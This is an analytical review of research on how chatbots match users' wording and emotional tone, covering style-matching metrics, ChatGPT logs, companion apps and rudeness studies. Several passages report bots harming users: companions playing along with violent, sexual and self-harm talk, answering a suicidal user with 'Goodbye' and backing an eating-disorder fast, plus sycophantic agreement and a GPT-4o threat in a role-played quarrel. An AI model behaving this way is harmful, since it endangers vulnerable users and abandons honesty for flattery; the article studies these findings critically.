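Swapping a and b in the LSM formula gives the same score, so LSM can't show who adapted to whom. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the possibility that two people used function words similarly before they spoke, so a high score may not mean that either adapted. Likewise, a user who likes tidy, formal prose may have written like a chatbot before talking to one.

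The order of messages helps show who is matching whom, since a reply can only respond to what came before it. But if a user's message resembles the bot's previous one, the user may have moved towards the bot, or the bot may already have moved towards the user. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each side's messages with the other's previous message in the same conversations, and checked whether either similarity grew from turn to turn.

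Whether a chatbot seems to be matching its user can depend on whether the analysis includes its first reply. In one study, the bot's similarity to its own user, relative to other users, fell over the conversation when that reply was included but stayed flat when it was left out. According to the same study, chat logs can't establish what caused what, and a firmer test would change the bot's style partway through a conversation.

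When researchers send a chatbot scripted messages, any adaptation must come from the chatbot, because the script is fixed. But this method can't show how users react, because no users take part.

These scores don't measure what users notice about a chatbot's style. If a bank's chatbot ended one reply with "lol", its LSM and overlap scores would barely change, but the customer would probably remember it. The same bot could use "the" twice as often without anyone noticing. Researchers have to ask users what they noticed.

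## What language models do with a user's wording

### Finishing other people's conversations

When a language model reads half of a conversation between two people and writes the next line, its line is usually more similar to the previous one than chance would predict, and often more similar than the line a person wrote at that point. Blevins and colleagues found this in sixteen models from two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. The models came in eight sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each with a pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version.

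Each model read at least the first five turns of a dialogue, then wrote the rest of one speaker's turns. The dialogues were 707 everyday conversations written by English learners, 1,000 conversations from films and 1,000 radio interviews. Sixteen models, each tested on all three collections, made 48 cases. The table shows the share of cases in which the model's lines resembled the preceding line significantly more than random lines did, or than the original human replies did.

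| Measure | More similar than random lines | More similar than human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.25% | 62.5% |
| Function words | 91.7% | 10.4% to 56.25%, depending on the class |
| Repeated words | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| Repeated names and other proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |

The perfect score for names is unsurprising, because a random line is usually about somebody else. The comparison with human replies is more informative. The models differed most from humans in repeating words and copying length.

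The result for length needs some caution because the models could write at most 40 tokens per turn, roughly 30 words, while turns in the radio interviews averaged 48. Hosts often ask short questions and guests answer at length, but a model playing the guest had to stop early, which kept its answer closer to the length of the question. The limit also stopped the tuned models from writing the long replies that chatbots are known for.

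### Tuning weakens the match, except for names

Instruction-tuned models generally matched the other speaker's wording less than their pretrained versions did, especially in the Gemma family. In one dialogue a speaker says, "Yes, our over-the-counter medicine is over there on that shelf." The largest pretrained Gemma answered, "Thank you." The tuned version answered, "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The "and" lowered its matching score because the other speaker hadn't used a conjunction. People used conjunctions in 39% of their lines, and the tuned Gemma added extra ones in 47% of its own.

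So the tuned model may simply use the word "and" often. That would make it look less accommodating, whereas a pretrained Llama's tendency to avoid quantifiers made it look more accommodating than it was. Some of the gap between tuned and pretrained models could come from such tendencies, even if both respond equally to the other speaker.

The pattern was reversed for names, which pretrained models repeated about as often as people did and tuned models repeated more often. Asked "Is the Hilton in Leeds any good?", a person might say "It's fine", whereas a tuned model is more likely to begin "The Hilton in Leeds is". Larger models matched slightly less on length, function words and names, but the differences were not significant.

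Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first line with all five turns before it. People's lines resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's. On most measures, the models' lines also most resembled the turns of the speaker they had taken over, so a model continuing as the customer wrote more like the customer than like the shop assistant. In an ordinary chat, the bot's earlier turns are its own replies, so the tendency to match earlier turns could keep the bot to its own style as strongly as it draws the bot towards the user's.

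None of these dialogues was spontaneous, and all were in English. The models were also told to continue a conversation, which is different from helping someone who wants an answer.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied conversations in which people did want an answer, using logs that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The measure, which researchers had earlier used on Twitter, was how much more often than usual a reply contains a feature when the previous message contained it.

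In all eight languages studied, ChatGPT matched its users' wording more than they matched its wording. In English, a class of function words was on average 6.8 percentage points more likely to appear in ChatGPT's reply if the user had just used it, compared with 3.5 points for users replying to ChatGPT. For the most common nouns, the figures were 44 points for ChatGPT and 14 for users. The relative gap on function words was smallest in English, where ChatGPT's figure was 95% higher than its users', and largest in Chinese, where it was 213% higher.

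People talking to other people scored between 2.0 and 3.6 points on function words and between 10 and 13 on nouns. Users therefore seem to match ChatGPT about as much as they would a person. That fits the older experiments in which people repeated a computer's grammar no more than a human's.

ChatGPT's lead is harder to interpret. The nouns included "code", "file", "story" and "character", and a useful answer to a question about a file will mention the file. ChatGPT's long replies also have more room to repeat a noun than a follow-up like "make it shorter" does. The logs contained roughly 15 times as much text per turn as the everyday human dialogues Blevins used for comparison.

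Function words are better evidence, but negations such as "not" and "never" account for much of the difference between ChatGPT and users. ChatGPT scored 21 points on negations, while users scored 8. Someone who writes "my code doesn't run" is likely to be told why it doesn't, whatever the bot's style. Without negations, ChatGPT's average falls from 6.8 to 5.0 and the users' from 3.5 to 2.9. Neither side had much room to show matching on prepositions, where the scores were 2.2 and 1.8, because nearly every long reply contains a preposition anyway.

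ChatGPT and its users did not steadily grow more alike. Ten of 32 tests for a trend from turn to turn were significant, and those trends went in both directions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted mostly in its first reply and then levelled off, while their users moved gradually towards GPT-4o in their use of personal pronouns. The two results are compatible, because someone who adjusts by the same small amount at every turn can still end up much closer to the other.

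### Low scores and how to raise them

Durandard and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about how much chatbots match users' style. They calculated language style matching (LSM) for about 52,000 English conversations between people and chatbots, drawn from two collections. In one collection, model averages ranged from 0.63 for an early Llama to 0.72 for Claude 2. In the other, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged about 0.68. These averages are all well below the 0.83 to 0.94 that the researchers cite as typical of human conversation. The score fell slightly after the first exchange and then stayed flat.

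Blevins and colleagues compared a model's short line with a human line from the same place in the same dialogue, whereas Durandard and colleagues compared chatbot replies with a general range for people chatting to each other. A person who responded to "write me a product description for a kettle" by writing one would also use far fewer pronouns than the message did, and would score badly. Low scores in real chats may therefore reflect what people ask chatbots to do more than how well the chatbots adapt.

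Durandard and colleagues also had models continue 571 excerpts from novels, so that the model's text and the original were at least the same kind of writing. LSM scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.82. Prepositions matched best and negations worst, partly because LSM penalizes differences more for rarer words.

The researchers then tried three ways of raising a small tuned Llama 3 model's language style matching (LSM) score on 300 prompts. In one, they asked the model for an empathetic and supportive persona. In another, they explained the LSM formula and told the model to score as high as it could.

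Their third method changed the model's choice of words directly. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. As the model generated a reply, a program compared the share of each class of function word so far with a target. If articles should make up 8% of the words but made up only 4%, the program raised the scores of "a" and "the". If there were too many articles, it lowered those scores.

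The model's LSM averaged 0.644 without help, 0.667 with the persona, 0.672 with the formula and 0.711 with the adjusted word scores. The gains were smaller on opening messages from real chats, where they might matter most. Even the adjusted word scores raised LSM only from 0.564 to 0.611 there. Getting the right number of articles into a reply is also a rather narrow kind of matching, which a user could easily miss.

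### Same subject, different style

Chatbots seem to match a user's meaning more than their style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) reports on 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides moved closer in meaning in about 77% of the conversations, but their style diverged in about 57%. The adjustment was also lopsided and "AI-led", which presumably means the AI did more of it.

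The 57% figure for style is a fairly slight lean towards divergence, because if each side's style changed at random, about half of all conversations would end with the two further apart. It also doesn't show that the AI was moving away from the user's style, since the gap can widen when a user changes style and the AI only partly follows. The figure for meaning is much further from half, perhaps because conversations tend to narrow down to one problem, such as a single line of a spreadsheet.

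*LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, by Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, reports a similar split in answers to questions. The models' answers were closer to the question in meaning, while people's answers were closer in style.

### Two copies of GPT-4o

When both speakers are models, researchers can choose the topic and how differently they write at the start. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different ways of speaking and had every pair discuss "What makes a day a good day?" Twelve of the 136 conversations got stuck in repeating patterns, leaving 124.

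For each grammatical pattern that an agent used in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether its partner had used the pattern in the first half, and whether an agent in an unrelated conversation had used it. The partner was more likely to have done so. For a pattern of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds by about 22%. The same analysis of 650 recorded telephone calls between people showed an increase of about 26%.

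Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of agents through 506 conversations, comparing their grammar in stretches of 200 words. The two gradually became more alike, with the biggest change near the beginning. That could happen without any adaptation if both agents slowly drifted from their assigned styles back to GPT-4o's default. Agents that did so would also come to resemble agents in other conversations. The first test guards against this by making that comparison, but the second does not.

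### Would any partner do?

Wang and colleagues tested whether players in their shape-describing game were adapting to a particular partner. They compared the odds that a turn contained shared wording in real pairs and in pseudo-pairs, whose members had never talked to each other. The odds ratio was 6.85 for people and 1.26 for GPT-5 agents (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.61). A ratio of 1 would mean that talking to each other made no difference, so the GPT-5 result is consistent with no effect or a modest one.

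GPT-5's long turns may have hidden a real difference, but the agents also didn't shorten their descriptions the way people do once they have agreed on a name. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, and the agents used about 90%. People came up with labels like "the batman", while an agent wrote of a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

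The agents had fewer chances than people to shorten their descriptions, because a game ended as soon as one of them gave away a shape's label. Each shape came up 1.72 times on average for the agents, against 3.93 for people. However, people already used shorter descriptions the second time a shape came up. Players also had no reason to be brief, and GPT-5 can type another fifty words without effort. More surprisingly, the agents made more mistakes as the game went on, when a shared history should have been most useful.

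Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a similar game and got a better result from GPT-5. Two players took turns describing ten abstract figures over 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. The pairs were two people, two GPT-5 agents, or a person and GPT-5. The people didn't know which kind of partner they had. Word overlap in the table is the share of distinct words that a description had in common with the pair's previous description of the same figure.

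| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy late in the game | Words per description at the end | Word overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 56 | about 0.86 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 | 0.30 |

The GPT-5 pairs started barely better than the mixed pairs and ended almost perfect, so they must have learned something from playing. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that the pairs formed real conventions, but their study didn't use pseudo-pairs or swap partners halfway through. Two copies of GPT-5 might settle on much the same descriptions in every game, so an agent from another pair would have understood them just as well. This explanation would fit both studies, since the agents would be learning which descriptions work for GPT-5 without needing to learn anything about a particular partner.

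The mixed pairs had no such advantage. People mostly compared the figures to things, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't take up. Two people playing together were more likely to reuse a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did the same with another GPT-5, but not when it was describing figures to a person.

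Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as people's, and it was more likely to reuse descriptions that had worked. About 59% of its partners thought it was human, up from 12%. But pairs of a person and GPT-5 still had lower accuracy and less word overlap than pairs of people.

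Style was therefore only part of the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and GPT-5 interpret the figures differently, so "the ice skater" may identify a figure for one but not the other. This may be less of a problem in ordinary chats, where the user and the chatbot usually work from the same text. If a user calls a 40-page contract "the beast", the chatbot doesn't need to recognize the resemblance to identify the document.

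### Class, country and rank

Even when a model adjusts to someone, it may be adjusting to a stereotype. For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from people of lower and higher socioeconomic status. They identified the lower-status group by topics such as poverty and frugality, and the higher-status group by hobbies such as golf and sailing. They had four models, including GPT-5, complete each text from its first 25 words, then compared the results with the originals on 94 measures of style.

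The models picked up some differences, such as the higher rate of pronouns and adverbs in the lower-status texts, but overall they adapted only slightly. Telling them to copy the "style, tone, and diction" of the opening made little difference. They changed their writing much more when told the writer's status, but they often exaggerated the differences. All four models then used even shorter words for lower-status writers than those writers used themselves, and even longer words for higher-status writers. Sometimes the change was in the wrong direction, as when Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for higher-status writers, who had in fact written shorter ones.

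The models had little evidence of the writers' styles, though. By one standard readability formula, the lower-status Reddit posts were at a school grade level of 7.04 and the higher-status ones at 7.18, a difference that is hard to detect in 25 words. Even when Bassignana and colleagues gave Gemma openings of up to 80 words, its style came no closer to the lower-status writers' and only a little closer to the higher-status writers'. They take this as a sign that higher-status style is easier for the model to imitate, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from one model on one site.

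Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, studied nationality in conversations between several chatbots and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They tested whether each side's earlier use of a type of word helped predict the other side's later use. Depending on the group of countries, users' words predicted the models' words for 47% to 81% of word types, and the models' words predicted the users' for 18% to 46%. As in the ChatGPT logs, the models adapted more than the users did.

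The differences between countries are less convincing. Models and users both appeared to adapt more in "indulgent" cultures, which place few restrictions on enjoying life, and Chang and Wang describe this as reciprocal. But a larger group of conversations produces more statistically significant results for both models and users, so a difference in group size could create the same pattern.

They also conclude that models and users grow more alike during a conversation, because they counted 58 of 98 types of words as converging. A type counted if its similarity rose faster than the average for all types. About half would pass that test even if similarity were falling for every type, so the result doesn't conflict with the flat trends in the ChatGPT logs.

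Leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates, and lower-status speakers tend to adjust their speech to higher-status speakers more than the reverse. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models act out conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef.

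In at least some models, pronoun use changed with role as it does in people. When GPT-4.1 played the subordinate, "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.3% of its words, compared with 1.7% when it played the boss. "We", "us" and "our" made up 2.9% of its words as the subordinate and 3.7% as the boss. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, and the two Llama models showed a much weaker one. Qwen and Phi, a Microsoft model, showed none.

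To measure adjustment to the partner, Vijjini and colleagues first recorded how speakers in each role talked to others in the same role, such as principals to principals. If pronouns made up 1% of a principal's words in those conversations and 4% of a teacher's, a principal talking to a teacher counted as coordinating when the principal's rate was closer to 4%. The Llama, Qwen and Phi models coordinated on 6 to 7 of the eight types of function words checked, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on about 4. Subordinates coordinated slightly more than bosses in every model, but the difference was not significant.

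A score of 4 out of 8 is what chance would give, so there is no sign that the GPT models adjusted to their partners. The higher scores are puzzling. In the pronoun example, both speakers coordinate only if the principal ends up above 2.5% and the teacher below it. That would mean they swapped styles, whereas in ordinary convergence they would meet somewhere in the middle. In some models both sides scored around 7, so this swap must have happened for most types of words. Mixed conversations may therefore differ from same-role ones in some way unrelated to accommodation.

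In the same simulations, models were somewhat more likely to go along with an unsafe request when it came from someone of higher rank.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 showed the clearest signs of rank in their pronouns and no sign of adjusting to their partners. They seem to have written the way bosses generally talk, whoever their partner was.

### Where the matching comes from

Blevins and colleagues trace the matching to pretraining. Many training documents have one author and one style, so a model that predicts text well will predict that the next sentence sounds like the last one. This explains why models match people without wanting to be liked, and why they also continue the style of a speaker whose part they have taken over. It also fits the finding that pretrained models generally match more than tuned ones, although habits such as avoiding quantifiers account for part of the difference.

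The results can also look like priming. Kandra and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, tended to complete a sentence with the same structure as one they had just read, so that "gave the boy a book" would make "showed the girl a picture" more likely than "showed a picture to the girl". Models also repeated names mainly from the most recent turn. Researchers usually think of priming in people as short-lived, but GPT-4o's grammar still reflected what its partner had said much earlier. Kandra and colleagues suggest this is because a model can draw on the exact words of the whole conversation, which a person would mostly have forgotten. If so, priming in a language model may just be context prediction over a short distance, with no need for a separate explanation.

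When a chatbot answers a carelessly written message in tidy paragraphs, the most likely cause is later training that rewards a house style, and context prediction can't explain it. Durandard and colleagues suggest that large tuned models have a stronger style of their own, which makes them less flexible. GPT-5 also seemed to follow a house style when it gave every partner long descriptions and didn't adopt the names people used for the figures.

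The evidence for this is indirect. Vijjini and colleagues compared models before and after they were tuned on people's preferences between answers, and found little difference in coordination. But even the earlier versions had already had some tuning, so they may already have had most of the house style. The ChatGPT logs can't be used to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning either. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5, and later models may have a stronger or weaker style.

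A chatbot's house style can itself produce some of the matching. Tuned models repeated names more than people did, and ChatGPT was especially likely to reuse its users' nouns. If training rewards answers that restate the question and stay on topic, a bot will repeat the user's subject words however the user writes. Someone who types "whats the deal w mortgages in spain" will get an answer in full, correctly capitalized sentences that repeats "mortgages" and "Spain".

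## What chatbots do with a user's emotional tone

A chatbot can write equally tidy paragraphs to everyone but be warmer with some users than others, so findings about its wording don't establish how it responds to emotion. The evidence on emotion seems to conflict. In Bardol's test, the assistant GPT-4 appeared to become more positive when its user was negative. In a study of companion apps, which people use for friendship, romance and role play, the bots appeared to match their users' moods.

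### Did GPT-4 rebound?

In Bardol's study, GPT-4 gave negatively worded questions about 14% negative, 58% neutral and 28% positive answers, which Bardol calls an "emotional rebound". Bardol also describes a "tone floor", a built-in resistance to negativity, because neutral and positive questions "virtually never" drew negative answers. But the abstract puts that rate at about 10% to 16%, a range that includes the 14% for negative questions. On these figures, the user's wording made no difference to how often GPT-4 answered negatively. That would be maintenance, and the "tone floor" would just be GPT-4's usual manner.

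The 14% is actually the share for all 156 answers. In the paper's transition table, negative questions drew more positive answers than neutral questions did, which looks like compensation. But that table has eight more positive answers and eight fewer negative ones than the paper's totals.

A single correction removes the conflict. The text says that 14 of the 52 negative questions drew negative answers, where the table has 6. Moving eight answers in that row from positive to negative makes every total come out right:

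| Wording | Negative answers | Neutral answers | Positive answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 14 | 28 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Neutral | 6 | 38 | 8 | +0.04 |
| Positive | 1 | 25 | 26 | +0.48 |

The average now rises at each step, and the slope between negative and neutral wording is about 0.12 instead of −0.19. In this version, GPT-4 matched the user's tone, though only weakly when it was negative, and there was no rebound. Confirming the correction would require checking the raw answers, which Bardol posted online.

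The results for sensitive topics, such as justice and drugs, support it. Negative wording drew 67% negative answers, neutral wording 8% and positive wording none. The slope across all three is about 0.53, the steepest in the paper, although Bardol concludes that the user's tone stopped mattering on these topics. If a third of the 45 prompts on these topics had negative wording, 67% would be ten negative answers, more than the six that the original table allows for all topics combined.

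The labels recorded GPT-4's position on Bardol's leading questions, though, so a "negative" answer to doubtful users could mean that it agreed with them. The corrected table may therefore show GPT-4 going along with users' opinions, which is closer to sycophancy than to matching their mood. None of the printed examples comes from a user who sounds upset. GPT-4 also answered each version only once, in at most 100 words, at a setting that makes answers vary between runs.

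*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites the rebound study as evidence that chatbots over-correct when a user is negative. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on a 2026 model.

### Companions that move with their users

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, mostly extracts of about five turns. A program scored each message from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions. The researchers estimated how much the bot's score for an emotion changed with that of the user message it was answering.

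| Emotion | Slope | Bots' average compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No clear difference |

Every slope is positive, so the bots reciprocated. (The paper's text gives the range as 0.089 to 0.333, which leaves out surprise.) But the slopes are all well below 1. If a user's joy score rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the bot's would rise by about 0.2. The same rise in a user's anger score would raise the bot's by only about 0.07.

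A slope below 1 means that a bot passes on only part of a change in a user's emotion. That is the opposite of amplifying it, though Chu and colleagues write that chatbots "amplify" their users' emotions. An emotion could escalate as it goes back and forth only if the bot's slope multiplied by the user's exceeded 1, so users would need a slope of more than 3 for joy and almost 9 for anger. If users also responded to bots with a slope of one-third, a jump of 0.9 in a user's joy would raise the bot's by 0.3, which would raise the user's by another 0.1, and the effect would soon die away.

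The true slopes could be steeper than the table suggests. The program sometimes misclassifies an emotion, and random errors in the users' scores flatten the line. The scores also measure the program's confidence that an emotion is present rather than how strong it is, so "I'm annoyed" and "I'm absolutely livid" might both score 0.9 for anger. Some bots may therefore have amplified their users' feelings without this method detecting it.

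The paper's case for amplification is based on emotional spikes. In each conversation, the researchers took the first user message that scored above 0.5 on an emotion and compared the bot's reply with the bots' overall average for that emotion. The replies scored above average for all eight emotions. This shows that the bots reacted, but not that their replies were more emotional than the users' messages. If bots averaged 0.02 for anger and one replied at 0.10 to a user at 0.70, the reply would count as escalation under this test, even though it was much less angry than the message.

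Two other results are less impressive than they look. The association between the user's main emotion and the bot's has a chi-squared value of 15,900.96, where zero would mean no association. But chi-squared grows with the number of messages, and the collection could contain as many as 98,000 pairs. With that many, the association would be only about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), and with half as many it would be about 0.21. The researchers also report that the average similarity between the two sides' emotions is 0.46, which they show is above zero. That test was almost certain to succeed, because the emotion scores can't be negative and so the similarity can't be either.

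The table's last column helps explain how a bot can seem to have a tone floor and still reciprocate. On average, the bots expressed less anger than their users, but they expressed more when their users did. Their usual tone was pleasant, and their accommodation slope, k, was small but positive. Someone who looked only at the average might have concluded that the bots were offsetting their users' anger.

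### Playing along

A moderation tool found extreme content, such as harassment, violence, sexual talk or self-harm, in about 27% of the companion conversations. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the bots' replies when users introduced such content. Bots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassment, and rarely refused. They were a little more careful about self-harm, politely refusing in about 12% of cases, but another 27% of replies were incoherent or avoided the subject. When one user wrote that they planned to end their life that night, the bot replied, "Goodbye". GPT-4.1 matched the human coders' labels only 61% of the time, so the reply percentages are rough.

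Much of this was role play, which makes the bots' emotions hard to interpret. When a user said they had murdered the bot's whole family, the bot called the user a monster and said it was very mad. The reply was angry, but it was also the obvious next line in the scene, and a calm reply would have been out of character.

The researchers say that users "overwhelmingly" start the harmful talk. Users produced more of it in the first turn, but over the first four turns bots crossed the threshold for harassment in 2,339 cases and users in 1,947. Bots also crossed the threshold for violence more often than users. A screenshot can also begin halfway through a conversation, so its first hostile message may be a reply to something the reader can't see. People post screenshots because they are funny or shocking, so the 27% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary companion chats.

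### A bot that keeps asking questions

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) simulated users instead of relying on what real users chose to post. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, play nine fictional people and chat with Replika, which was set up as each one's boyfriend or girlfriend. Eight of the characters had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder. The ninth was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner.

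Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's 1,674 replies, and caring in 20.7%. Anger, annoyance and disgust were each the main emotion in less than 1%. The simulated users' messages were most often neutral or expressed approval, desire or confusion, a different mix from Replika's replies.

However, these totals can't distinguish maintenance from compensation. Replika's replies may have expressed as much curiosity about a pleasant weekend as about a panic attack, or they may have become more caring as users became more distressed. A transition table from each user emotion to each reply emotion would help show which. Juneja and Lomidze also classed 90.9% of the replies as "supportive reinforcement and mirroring", but that category includes sympathy (such as "That sounds really hard") and reassurance as well as echoing the user.

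GPT-5, used as a classifier, labeled 15.2% of the replies harmful. The rate was 65.8% when the simulated user had just announced a risky plan. In one exchange, a simulated user with an eating disorder felt awful about having eaten and wanted to eat nothing the next day. Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." Replika went along with the user's plan, although its encouraging tone contrasted with the user's shame. A measure of emotional mirroring would have missed this problem, and telling Replika to be warmer would not have fixed it.

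Replika changed the subject or set a boundary in only 79 replies, and the classifier judged one of those harmful. It set a boundary in 23 of them, 18 of which were to the incel character. Only about 2% of the labels on the simulated users' messages were for hostility, so the study provides little evidence of how Replika treats an angry user, though the replies to the incel character might mean it responds firmly to aggression.

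When the researchers repeated the test on Character.ai, 46.9% of its replies were neutral and 15.1% were caring, so curiosity may be more typical of Replika than of companion chatbots in general. Character.ai also gave harmful replies more often than Replika did, in 35.7% of cases. All the scenarios were either risky or intimate, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

The Replika results seem to contradict the Reddit study, in which bots echoed a range of emotions, but the two studies used different lists of emotion labels. Juneja and Lomidze used 28, including curiosity and caring. Chu and colleagues kept only eight, without those two. If a user writes "my dog died" and the bot replies "Oh no, what happened?", Juneja and Lomidze could label the reply curious or caring, while Chu and colleagues would have to score it on sadness, surprise and the other six. The bots in the two studies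 may have behaved more similarly than the results suggest.

### What happens when the user is rude

A chatbot can mildly reciprocate a user's rudeness by being a little less helpful. Quan and Chen found that ChatGPT gave shorter, less positive answers to impolite prompts than to polite ones, though it wasn't openly rude.

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) report a much stronger reaction. They had ChatGPT respond to each turn of five real parking arguments from YouTube videos, with access to the earlier turns. As the arguments went on, ChatGPT increasingly returned the rudeness, though it often implied an insult where a person would have stated one. It could also be direct, and Euronews (2026) quotes it threatening to "key your fucking car". OpenAI told Euronews that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

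The researchers call this a moral dilemma between being polite and being humanlike. But they had asked ChatGPT to take part in a quarrel between drivers, where a convincing driver would probably swear. GPT-4o's training didn't stop it from writing abuse in that role, but this doesn't show that it would abuse a customer who swore at it about a refund.

The rudeness score is also flawed because it adds points for length, as well as for insulting phrases, taboo words and "you". In the paper's worked example, each extra word adds about 0.16 points. At that rate, a courteous 40-word reply without "you" would score about 5.2, while "you fucking idiot" would score about 4.1. Chatbots tend to write at length, so comparing them with people on this score needs care.

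A chatbot's swearing isn't by itself evidence that it is matching the user's tone. Newer models swear more than older ones, but TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* quotes a report's author as finding that they do it when stuck, "and mostly to themselves".

### Rude prompts and good answers

Most of the publicity about rudeness to chatbots has concerned its effect on the quality of their answers, not on their tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, describes a Penn State test in which GPT-4o did better on 50 multiple-choice questions as the prompts became ruder. A multiple-choice answer has no tone, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o was curt in return. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this result with studies that favoured politeness and concludes that the effect isn't stable from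 one generation of models to the next.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in English, Hindi and Spanish. The researchers sent 1,500 prompts to five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 22,500 replies. Some prompts apologised for bothering the model. Others were insulting, such as "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." Each model answered in a fresh chat, after a polite conversation, and after a rude one.

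According to the abstract, polite prompts improved the answers by up to 11%, but the results of the significance tests were more mixed. In English, the politeness of the prompt made no reliable difference, but replies scored 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 after a polite conversation than after a rude one. In Spanish, blunt, challenging prompts reliably produced higher-scoring replies than friendly ones, by 0.068. In Hindi, neither the prompt's tone nor the earlier conversation had a reliable effect.

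The score averages eight measures, including coherence, readability and conciseness. None measures whether the answer is true, and only one, toxicity, has much to do with tone. Another compares the reply with the user's earlier questions. If those questions were full of insults, a polite reply would resemble them less and could score lower. Mehta and colleagues found that rude conversations lowered this measure and clarity most, so part of the apparent drop in quality may have come from models staying polite.

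Data from real users have a different weakness, which is that a bot's failures can provoke the hostility. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, covers a report by the company Searchable that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Searchable analysed millions of messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude up to September 2026. According to a Taiwanese news story, 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, the bots solved 24% of problems when users were insulting and 35% when they weren't. Earlier failures could explain this gap, because 52% of the hostile messages came after the bot had ignored an instruction, got something wrong or misunderstood the request, and a bot that has already failed twice is more likely to fail again.

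### Are companions really different from assistants?

The type of product doesn't predict tone very well in these studies. ChatGPT, an assistant, made threats when researchers gave it a part in an argument, while Replika, a companion, was almost never angry. The role a bot is playing and what the user has just said may matter more than whether its maker sells it as an assistant or a companion.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as matching a mood. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable chatbots are, gives its top marks for "perfect emotional mirroring" when a user writes, "I finally got into MIT!" *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a test in which a calm, understanding reply to an angry user counts as a good match. A bot could do well on both tests with a steep slope for joy and a shallow one for anger. The companion bots on Reddit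 roughly fit this pattern, with a slope for joy about three times their slope for anger.

A real difference between companions and assistants is still plausible, because a companion bot that never responded to affection would soon lose customers. Researchers could test this by sending the same calm, sad, happy and angry messages to both kinds of bot and scoring the replies with the same labels. They could then swap the roles, asking the assistant to play a romantic partner and the companion to explain a tax form. If the assistant became as emotional as the companion usually is, the difference would come mainly from the role.

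## How developers set the amount of matching

A developer can use written principles that guide training, or the system prompt, to influence how closely a chatbot matches its users. A developer can also write a program that measures each user message and changes the prompt before every reply.

### Principles from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a section called "Be approachable" sets a warm, empathetic and helpful default style and covers how to adapt it. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, and its style guidelines rank low enough that context alone can override them. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the model may swear without separate permission. A user who writes in slang could presumably loosen the default in the same way.

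The Spec therefore lets a model match a user's style but doesn't specify how much. It is stricter about content, because the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrased it. The accommodation slope may be positive for style but should be zero for facts.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason for publishing such rules, since people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does. Someone who writes bluntly and gets colder replies than a polite colleague might want to know whether OpenAI intended that, and they couldn't tell from a rule that only gives the model general permission to adapt.

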